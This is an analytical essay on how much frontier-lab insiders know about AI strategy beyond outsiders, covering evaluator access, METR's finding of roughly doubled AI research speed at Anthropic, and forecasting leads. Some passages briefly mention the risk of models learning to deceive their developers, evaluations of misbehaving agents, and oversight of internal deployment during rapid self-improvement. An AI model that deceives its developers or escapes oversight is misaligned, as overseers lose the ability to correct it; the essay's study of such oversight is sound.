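# What frontier AI lab insiders know about AI strategy that outsiders do not

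## What counts as strategic knowledge, and who inside a lab has it?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their staff work with new models before the public does, and they also see test results, plans and internal arguments that may never leave the company. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a model it called Model 2. Staff were already using it heavily for coding, generating data and agent work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself), but customers had no access to it and the company had no plan to release it. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on an internal test of 449 real research problems from Anthropic's own work. Claude Mythos 5, the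 released flagship by which outsiders would have judged Anthropic before the report, scored 50.3%.

Private information is a fact that a company holds and the public lacks when the public makes a judgment. Model 2 was private information until that day. An insider is a current employee or leader of a frontier lab, or an outsider to whom a lab temporarily gives comparable access, though this access varies a lot. Strategic questions are about how AI development will go as a contest and a business, and they come in four kinds.

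| Kind | A typical question | Private information that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| State of the race | Whose best model is ahead, counting the unreleased ones? | Test scores of internal models; what staff hear about rivals |
| Release incentives | Will the company release its next model, hold it back or sell a restricted version? | Readiness reviews, customer demand, what managers fear from competitors |
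| Internal capability forecasts | What will the next models be able to do, and when? | The company's own projections; early results from training |
| Compute plans | How many chips will the company have next year, and what will it do with them? | Contracts, delivery dates, the split between research and paying customers |

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run models.

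Labs keep much of this knowledge in writing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of what the company showed it. The list includes benchmark scores for internal models, the compute used for each part of training, and forecasts of a future model's performance. It doesn't mention rivals' models or release decisions. METR was studying neither, so their absence proves little. Still, it is unsurprising, because a company can measure its own models but mostly has to guess about a competitor's, and managers probably make release decisions more in conversation than in spreadsheets.

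### Facts, skill and a part in the decision

People who credit insiders with special insight may mean that insiders have private information, have the technical skill to build and train the models, or take part in decisions, as when an executive picks the release date or signs the chip contract.

Technical skill is probably the weakest guide to strategy. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued this in December 2024. They point out that universities have as much AI expertise as industry, and that most forecasts of AI progress are crude extrapolations of a trend, which don't require deep expertise. They also argue that business and social factors shape the course of AI at least as much as technical ones, and that technical people overrate the technical factors and become overconfident. This seems right for most strategic questions. An engineer may be able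 to halve the cost of a training run without knowing whether the company has leased another data centre, while the lawyer who drafted the lease knows this but may understand nothing about training.

Skill helps people interpret private facts once they have them, but only to a limited extent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were about as unsure as the evaluators.

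Helping to make a decision gives someone a different sort of knowledge about it. A forecaster can estimate a 60% chance of a release before Christmas, while the executive who sets the date only has to estimate whether something will interfere or whether they will change their mind.

Lab leaders do change their minds, or at least their plans. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November was much narrower, as several safety researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Altman probably had as much say over the programme as almost anyone, yet an outsider who relied on his promise to predict what OpenAI would do that autumn would have been wrong. OpenAI told NPR that it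 expects to deepen the arrangements over time, so it may still keep the promise.

### Who knows what inside a company

Private information is spread unevenly within a lab because companies restrict sensitive facts to the people who need them, a practice called compartmentalisation. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows. That outside researcher talks to lab staff all the time, and someone who only reads the news knows much less.

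The chief executive has the widest view and takes part in most of the decisions. A few deputies come close, and whoever runs finance or infrastructure may know the compute plans better than any of the lab's scientists. The board of directors has formal authority over the chief executive but depends on managers for its facts. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, later said that the board learned of the launch from Twitter.

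Research leads run the training, so they find out early how a new model is turning out, and they presumably have to argue for their share of the compute. They may know only what colleagues tell them about contracts and release dates.

Ordinary technical staff get a new model when it's ready for general use inside the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. From that day, employees know something important that the public doesn't. But using the model every day doesn't tell them what is happening across the company. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on how much of the recent speedup in research came from AI, even though their own work had sped up.

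Someone has to assemble that wider picture from records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report from February 2026, mentions internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models. The people who compile the results, whatever their rank, learn much more about the company than an engineer who contributes one answer to the survey.

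Safety staff are well placed to learn about some strategic matters but not others. Anthropic's Risk Report includes a review process before internal deployment (the use of a model inside the company that made it), so the reviewers should see a model before most of their colleagues. Much of what they learn is about safety. Of everything that employees know and outsiders don't, Buck and Anders rate knowledge of safety work highest, in particular how companies train models to behave as intended and what goes wrong when they try. That knowledge is valuable, but safety staff can infer little from it about other matters, such as how many chips the company has on order.

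All these people's inside knowledge is mostly limited to their own company. An Anthropic employee has to wait for news of OpenAI's next model much as a journalist does. But Buck and Anders say some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and Buck often hears gossip about one lab from friends at another.

### Outsiders with partial access

Evaluators working under contract with labs can see some, but not all, of what the labs keep from outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. For a month, METR had access across four companies, which no employee of any of them had. METR used this access to assess the risk of misbehaving AI agents, but it would also be relevant to judging which company was ahead.

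*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that in its later work at Anthropic, METR saw internal training data and staffing figures and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests. In the earlier case, METR had access to the models but not to most of the company's records, and it isn't obvious which kind of access made it more of an insider.

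Access widened again in October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and that the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

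OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations taking part. Each one's access depends on its task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list that includes source code, training data and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. Many employees probably never see all of that. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's evaluators, the company has to be brought in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody in the programme can read the company's internal Slack. An assessor could therefore know one training run in great detail and still not know what employees are all discussing among themselves.

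People who know something may also not be free to publish it. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. At Anthropic, METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

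Anthropic's Risk Report has a public version and a private version that METR was allowed to read. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of 2, which Anthropic had made one of its early warning thresholds. Readers of that version could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

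### Decisive knowledge or an informed guess?

METR admitted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It was asking for deference, which means moving your belief toward another person's because of who they are, and not only because of the reasons they give. A person has standing on a question when they can claim extra weight for their judgment because of what they know or can do. Private facts plainly can give someone a claim to be heard, whether or not they are enough to make that person an expert in the philosophers' sense.

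The strong version of the case for insiders is that they hold decisive knowledge, and that outsiders who disagree with them mostly do so because they lack it. The pace of progress in 2026 is a good example. Mowshowitz writes that, going by public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and had otherwise kept to its old rate. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included, so an outsider could reason well from the public record and still be wrong. But Mowshowitz is an outsider himself, and METR's findings did not surprise him. He had already reached much the same view from public evidence and the labs' open statements, so at least the outline of what insiders knew was available to anyone who believed the labs.

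Sceptics argue that insiders are guessing like everyone else and have a stake in the answer. Narayanan and colleagues argue that so many companies are close to the state of the art that private information gives insiders a lead of a few months at most, which matters little in a three-year forecast. They also recall that insiders used to hint at alarming things the public didn't know. When whistleblowers came forward, they revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety processes, but most of what they said about the safety of the models was the same speculation as everyone else's. Lab leaders also have a commercial interest in what they predict. Even the disclosure of Model 2 may have had a commercial motive. It came shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, and 吕 reads it as a signal to investors that the company was still at the frontier.

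Part of this dispute disappears once the forecasting horizon is specified. Buck and Anders estimate that an employee's private information is worth about 2.5 months of foresight, not far from the sceptics' figure. That much foresight helps little in forecasting the world of 2029, but it could be nearly all someone needs to predict what a company will release next quarter.

The stake is harder to deal with, because it can spoil the testimony of someone who really does know. A likelihood ratio is a way to say by how much. It measures how much more probable a statement is if the claim behind it is true than if the claim is false, and it tells a listener how far to move:

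odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone is buying an old house, and four in five houses of that age have a sound roof, so the odds of a sound roof are 4 to 1. The seller, who has lived there for twenty years, says the roof is sound. If 98% of sellers with sound roofs say this, but so do 70% of sellers with leaking ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4, and the odds rise to 5.6 to 1. The seller knows the roof best, but this assurance raises the buyer's confidence only from 80% to about 85%.

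A roofer who spends half an hour up a ladder knows the house far less well. But if roofers pass 95% of sound roofs and only 5% of leaking ones, a sound roof is 19 times as likely to pass as a leaking one. A pass therefore raises the odds that the roof is sound from 4 to 1 (80%) to 76 to 1 (about 99%).

Suppose instead the seller says the roof leaks. On the same figures, 30% of sellers with leaking roofs admit it, and 2% of sellers with sound roofs say so by mistake. The likelihood ratio is therefore 15, and the buyer's probability of a leak rises from 20% to about 79%. So a seller with twenty years in the house can shift the buyer's estimate by five percentage points or by nearly sixty, depending on how often sellers would say the same thing if it were false.

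## How many months ahead of the public are insiders?

The estimate of about 2.5 months comes from a 2026 thought experiment by Buck Shlegeris of Buck and Anders. He imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know n months from now and a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information an employee normally gets. The estimate is the value of n at which he would be indifferent between the two, if he cared only about learning things that help make AI go well.

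The figure is therefore an estimate of how far ahead a crystal ball would have to show public news to be as valuable overall as what employees know. It doesn't mean that employees learn each fact 2.5 months before everyone else, since some of what they know becomes public within days and some never does. The ball also shows news from every company, while an employee mostly sees news from one.

Shlegeris's estimate is relative to what he knows himself, and he is unusually well informed. Most of the lab researchers he knows tell him only what their employers would approve of, but occasionally one volunteers what seems to be an important company secret. His crystal ball therefore shows future rumours as well as future publications. An employee's advantage over someone who relies on newspapers would be 2.5 months plus the time rumours take to reach print, which Shlegeris doesn't estimate.

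Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. If that is worth 2.5 months, the chief executive is at most roughly five months ahead of the outsider. Shlegeris doesn't do this calculation himself, and it assumes that months of foresight can be added together.

All of this is Shlegeris's own judgment, and he says he isn't very sure of it. He asked some lab employees for their estimates, and the median was similar to his. That gives his estimate some support, since employees can remember what they didn't know before they were hired. But he doesn't say how many he asked, and they were all people willing to discuss the matter with him. He would like someone to do a proper survey.

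### Where the 2.5 months come from

Shlegeris gets to his total by considering safety practice, model capabilities and algorithms in turn, without giving a separate number for each.

He cares most about safety practice. Employees know what problems come up in training, how their company prevents misuse, and how it carries out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know little about how labs combine character training with the training that makes models more capable, and the details could affect whether a model learns to deceive its developers. In a reply to Buck and Anders on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter disputes this example, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish a fair amount about character training.

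Employees also learn which colleagues are trustworthy and whether managers are likely to make good decisions under pressure. This isn't exactly secret, but outsiders find it hard to judge. It is also the safety knowledge most useful for strategic questions, because the same managers decide what to release. The 2.5-month estimate depends so heavily on safety knowledge that it measures something rather different from a lead on strategy, and it leaves out contracts and compute plans entirely.

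The second area is capabilities, where insiders once had long leads, such as the roughly seven months between the end of GPT-4's initial training and its release. By the time Shlegeris wrote, he thought competition was forcing companies to release models soon after training and testing them, so staff learned about capabilities only slightly before outsiders. Insiders could be surprised too; the reaction to ChatGPT seems to have astonished even the people who built it.

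Shlegeris ranks algorithms last. His main evidence is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, aren't far behind the best closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data. If the leading labs had many valuable secrets, the gap should be larger. He allows some exceptions. Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them, and knowing them would have helped an outsider predict progress. OpenAI was also secretive at first about using reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to improve a model's step-by-step reasoning. Shlegeris hears that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about it.

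The comparison with open-weight models is the weakest step. Open-weight developers probably trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger closed models, a technique called distillation. Shlegeris concedes that this makes their algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are. One commenter had the impression that labs have kept many trade secrets from the public, and that ideas spread between labs much more readily than to open developers. Another argued that open-weight developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks, so their models lag further behind on everything else. That commenter still agreed that labs have few important secrets, and attributed most of the labs' advantage to compute.

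Other replies mentioned what the crystal ball leaves out. Someone who reads all of a lab's results still learns less than someone who can run experiments there, use each result to choose the next experiment, and ask colleagues about theirs. Another commenter said that people inside labs work on some ideas for years before anyone knows whether they will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the commenter found them far more informative than what people post on Twitter.

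Shlegeris deliberately excludes the benefit of using new models early, which may be large. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, on the period when only OpenAI had its model Astra. He said productivity rose so much that the team moved some plans forward six months, from mid-2027 to the company's autumn developer conference. Sottiaux was boasting about a product, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the new schedule was private until he posted it, and even an outsider who had the old one would have expected those plans six months too late.

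Working at a lab can also make people less well informed. Employees who are convinced their company has the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it. The commenter who raised this compared them to established firms that knew about a start-up but thought it irrelevant. Such a loss is hard to detect with Shlegeris's method, which covers only what a new employee would gain.

### The 2024 case against deference

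In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues put the lead at "at most a few months" and drew a much harsher conclusion. They wrote just after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had assured people that larger models would keep bringing progress for some years, but many were now saying that future progress would come from other approaches. Narayanan and colleagues found very little new information to explain the change. They concluded that insiders didn't "have any kind of crystal ball" and had been guessing all along.

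They thought the lead was short, partly because some companies near the frontier published their models and methods. They also gave little weight to technical expertise, because so much depends on social and commercial conditions. For example, the future of self-driving cars depended partly on how far the public would tolerate experiments on its roads, and the future of larger models depended partly on whether they made business sense.

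Narayanan and colleagues gave insiders less weight mainly because of their commercial interests. Their example is Ilya Sutskever, who had reason to talk up scale while OpenAI was raising money. By late 2024 he was running a start-up with far less capital than its competitors and saying that the age of scaling had ended. This shift is consistent with commercial bias but doesn't prove much, because the evidence about scaling had also changed and an honest researcher might have changed their mind too. Narayanan and colleagues say only that "perhaps" the new incentive explains it.

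They recommended that journalists, policymakers and AI researchers stop deferring to insiders' predictions about technology, and especially about its effects on society. In a blog post on 19 December, the software developer Willison (2024) recommended the essay as the most insightful on the subject in a long time.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 the next day. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* describes o3's large gains on very difficult benchmarks and notes that several major news outlets still ran headlines the day after about AI progress slowing down. OpenAI's staff presumably knew some of o3's scores while outsiders were arguing about the slowdown. The results contradicted those headlines more than they contradicted Narayanan and colleagues, who had called it premature to declare scaling dead and expected rapid short-term gains from models that compute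 for longer before they answer. Still, a few weeks of private information would have been very useful to anyone forecasting the next month of AI progress.

Researchers often track AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every 7 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Extrapolating a trend may take little expertise, as the 2024 essay argued, but anyone who extrapolated the earlier trend underestimated progress.

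Some well-informed outsiders also learned a lot when private information came out. After METR published its study of Anthropic, Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies whether AI could set off runaway progress, wrote that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised and was improving faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls this a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner. He changed his view less on whether automation would then accelerate progress all the way to superintelligence, partly because a shortage of compute might still hold it back.

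### What a few months are worth

Shlegeris and the 2024 essay agree that insiders' lead is short. A short lead matters more in short forecasts than in long ones. The middle column of this table shows what share of the forecast period a 2.5-month lead covers.

| Length of forecast | Share covered by the lead | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 83% | 59% |
| 1 year | 21% | 11% |
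| 3 years | 7% | 4% |

The last column uses a simple model in which forecasts go wrong through independent surprises of about the same size each month, so the typical error grows with the square root of the time ahead. An insider making a one-year forecast faces only 9.5 months of surprises, which makes their typical error about 11% smaller than an outsider's (√9.5 versus √12). Under this model, the 2024 essay was right about its example, the three-year forecast, but its conclusion doesn't apply to next quarter's releases.

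Calendar months also hold different amounts of progress at different times. If the time horizon grows at a steady rate, the lead is worth

factor = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 7 months, someone 2.5 months ahead knows about models that can handle tasks about 1.3 times as long as public models can. At the newer rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the factor is about 1.6, which would have taken nearly five months at the old rate. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so a model 2.5 months further along the newer trend would reach about 44 hours.

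These factors are fairly robust as descriptions of METR's measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which keeps the factor between about 1.5 and 1.7. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects internal and public models alike doesn't change the ratio between their horizons.

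The extra length is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly steadily with each doubling of task length. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past the 2-to-30-minute range, so the finding mostly complicates comparisons with older models.

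Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's measure gave task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a lead of 2.5 months is worth less than a factor of 1.6 in everyday research. Here the inside information implied slower progress than outsiders were inferring from benchmarks, so private information needn't make insiders expect faster progress.

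An important weakness of the table is that it treats surprises as independent, while a change in the trend persists. Suppose an outsider still believes that the time horizon doubles every 7 months, and an insider has correctly noticed that it now doubles every 3.6 months. Over one year, the outsider expects it to grow about 3-fold and the insider about 10-fold. Over three years, the outsider expects 35-fold growth and the insider about 1,000-fold. Early news of a changed trend therefore helps most in long forecasts, where the table shows almost no advantage for insiders.

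Insiders will seldom get clear early evidence that the rate of progress has changed. One very good model may be a fluke, and by the time several more have confirmed a new trend, the public may have seen most of them. Insiders also can't know whether the new rate will last three years. But if they do notice a real change first, then for a few months they can make much better long-range forecasts than anyone outside.

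### Will the lead grow?

Shlegeris expected insiders' lead to shrink at first, because competition would push companies to release models faster. He thought this pressure would probably now prevent OpenAI from keeping a leading model to itself for seven months. He expected the lead to grow again if one company pulled well ahead of its competitors, for example because its AI was speeding up its research. That company could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker ones.

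By November 2026, the lead may already have been growing for a different reason, concern about safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. The companies were struggling to make these models safe enough to release, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

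This undermines an assumption behind both short estimates. Companies that are close to each other can still all move further ahead of the public, which catches up only when one of them releases or publishes something. If they never released their best models, a crystal ball that showed future public information might never show those models, and months would stop being a useful measure of the lead. The public would still learn something from the models' results. Mills notes that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which showed everyone roughly how good that model was at mathematics.

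Faster releases wouldn't necessarily keep outsiders informed either. Companies increasingly sell finished applications, such as coding agents and research assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model than direct access does. Shlegeris mentions regulation as a pressure toward keeping outsiders informed. California's SB-53 already requires companies to report to the state's emergency services office every three months on risks from models they use internally.

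He worries most about a period when AI rapidly improves itself. The leading company would then have the least reason to release its models, and he might stop hearing the gossip he relies on. Two months of progress could make much outside research irrelevant, and the public might be consulted only after the company had made irreversible decisions.

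## What do insiders know about the capabilities of coming models?

OpenAI kept o1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, secret for at least ten months. Buck and Anders count from November 2023, when the project already existed under the codename Q*, to the release in September 2024. The gap between GPT-4's pretraining (its initial training on a huge body of text) and its release was shorter, at seven months. Anthropic disclosed Mythos sooner, publishing test results a month after staff began using the model, although it had no plan to release it at that point.

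These lags start and stop at different points, so they don't show that insiders' lead has fallen from ten months to one. When OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, it still had months of tuning and testing to do. In November 2023 its researchers had a promising method, but they couldn't have known exactly how good the finished product would be. The one-month lag for Mythos began when Anthropic was already using the model internally, and it ended when outsiders could read its scores, not when they could try it. The lag would be longer if it were measured as GPT-4's was, from the end of pretraining to public release.

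Later in 2026, some of Anthropic's unreleased models were only slightly different from its public ones, at least on benchmarks. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a graph of both from METR's study of the company. Two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, each have the same date on the graph as a public model and differ from it by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. But a broad index can miss differences that matter to staff, such as Model 2's clear lead over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own research problems.

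### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study comes closest to an experiment on what access is worth. METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs for years, so its researchers were already well informed. Mowshowitz writes that they hadn't expected substantial acceleration. After eleven weeks, most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the study had no control group. Anthropic released at least one new model during those weeks, with new figures on how much AI was helping, so the researchers might have changed their minds somewhat without any access.

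Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, using interviews and internal records. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

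METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth rate since October 2025 with its earlier rate.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be a surprise |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
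| Index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. Even the lower end of the interval is a large speedup, but Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how difficult the tasks are relative to each other. If the hardest tasks are all about equally hard, a model that suddenly solves many of them has improved less than if their difficulty varies widely. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

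METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In either case, the index alone isn't enough to distinguish a modest speedup from a near tripling. METR settled on 2 partly because of other evidence, much of which it couldn't publish.

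All this concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program or another model can grade. Much of a researcher's work is messier, and Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures gives some reason to expect slower progress on that work. The best models also get nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, so further improvement hardly shows.

METR was less sure why progress had sped up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training,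 although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

### What the public models seemed to show

People who followed Anthropic's public models in 2026 saw a large jump when Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, appeared. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, suggests the jump might be temporary. Leaked information indicated that Mythos belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so the company might have used more compute on it than the trend predicted. If so, progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. The post found no reliable compute estimates for recent models and left the question open.

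*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, which had the compute figures, could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason for the acceleration. This is perhaps the clearest benefit of access in the study, because the outside analyst had asked a sensible question and lacked only the numbers to answer it.

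The scores of unreleased models undermined the idea of a single jump, because they kept climbing quickly after Mythos. The new scores barely changed the size of the estimate. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had already published a figure of about 1.7 in the system card (the test report released with a model) for Haiku, and the newer internal models raised this to about 1.9.

There may still have been a jump. dprkay expected a substantial one with Mythos, followed by moderate acceleration as staff used the model in their research. A jump plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits METR's graph quite well. If that is what happened, the lasting speedup is smaller than 1.9, and a forecaster who extends the steeper 1.9 line would overestimate future capabilities.

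The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more fundamental objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. Public data show that Anthropic's progress did speed up in late 2025, even without counting internal models. But OpenAI had roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents then because they weren't good enough. Since each company sped up only once, and by about the same factor, nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

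Public data support the first half of this argument. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, fitted different curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has moved to a steeper trend line and may well stay on it. On METR's view, AI is now a major reason progress stays fast, and better AI could speed it up further. METR thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, so reinforcement learning could still have started the acceleration. But METR also has to explain how AI became the main cause when the slope hardly changed. It may have a good explanation, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking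 that AI is the main cause today.

### What Anthropic told the public, METR and investors

Anthropic's public risk report of 14 August put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2, but it also included some warning signs. Benzinga (2026) reported the same day that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, and that the company had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

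METR calculated from the figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was therefore accurate on that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." In its review of the report, METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low.

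On 5 November, 83 days after the public report, the public learned how close the estimate had been. That gap of about 2.7 months happens to be close to Shlegeris's 2.5. The correction might have taken longer, or never come, if Anthropic hadn't let METR see the private version.

Private evidence can also be weak. Reviewing Anthropic's risk report from February, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little information about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging such things about their own work. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had come out since. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before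 fully automating it, which was METR's own main finding six months later.

By early November Anthropic had filed an S-1, the registration document that US law requires for its planned stock market listing. False statements in an S-1 can carry legal liability. Cotra quotes Anthropic as writing there that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from more capable models, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

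Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the study nor saw the redacted material. From the public version, Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The second condition is easy to satisfy because it requires only plausibility. Whether the first is met is more doubtful. METR measured progress against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If progress was faster in some earlier period, the current rate could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the fastest sustained rate, so the cautious phrase "may imminently meet" wasn't necessarily evasive.

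### Who changed their minds

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts more than most. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast for November 2026 was the most aggressive the group published, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance.

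The group's main forecast is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is roughly AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

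The group's methods gave somewhat different dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgment about which research to pursue) gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated futures that matched METR's 1.7, and a later date when those futures also had to match the group's own estimate of a 1.2-times speedup in May 2026.

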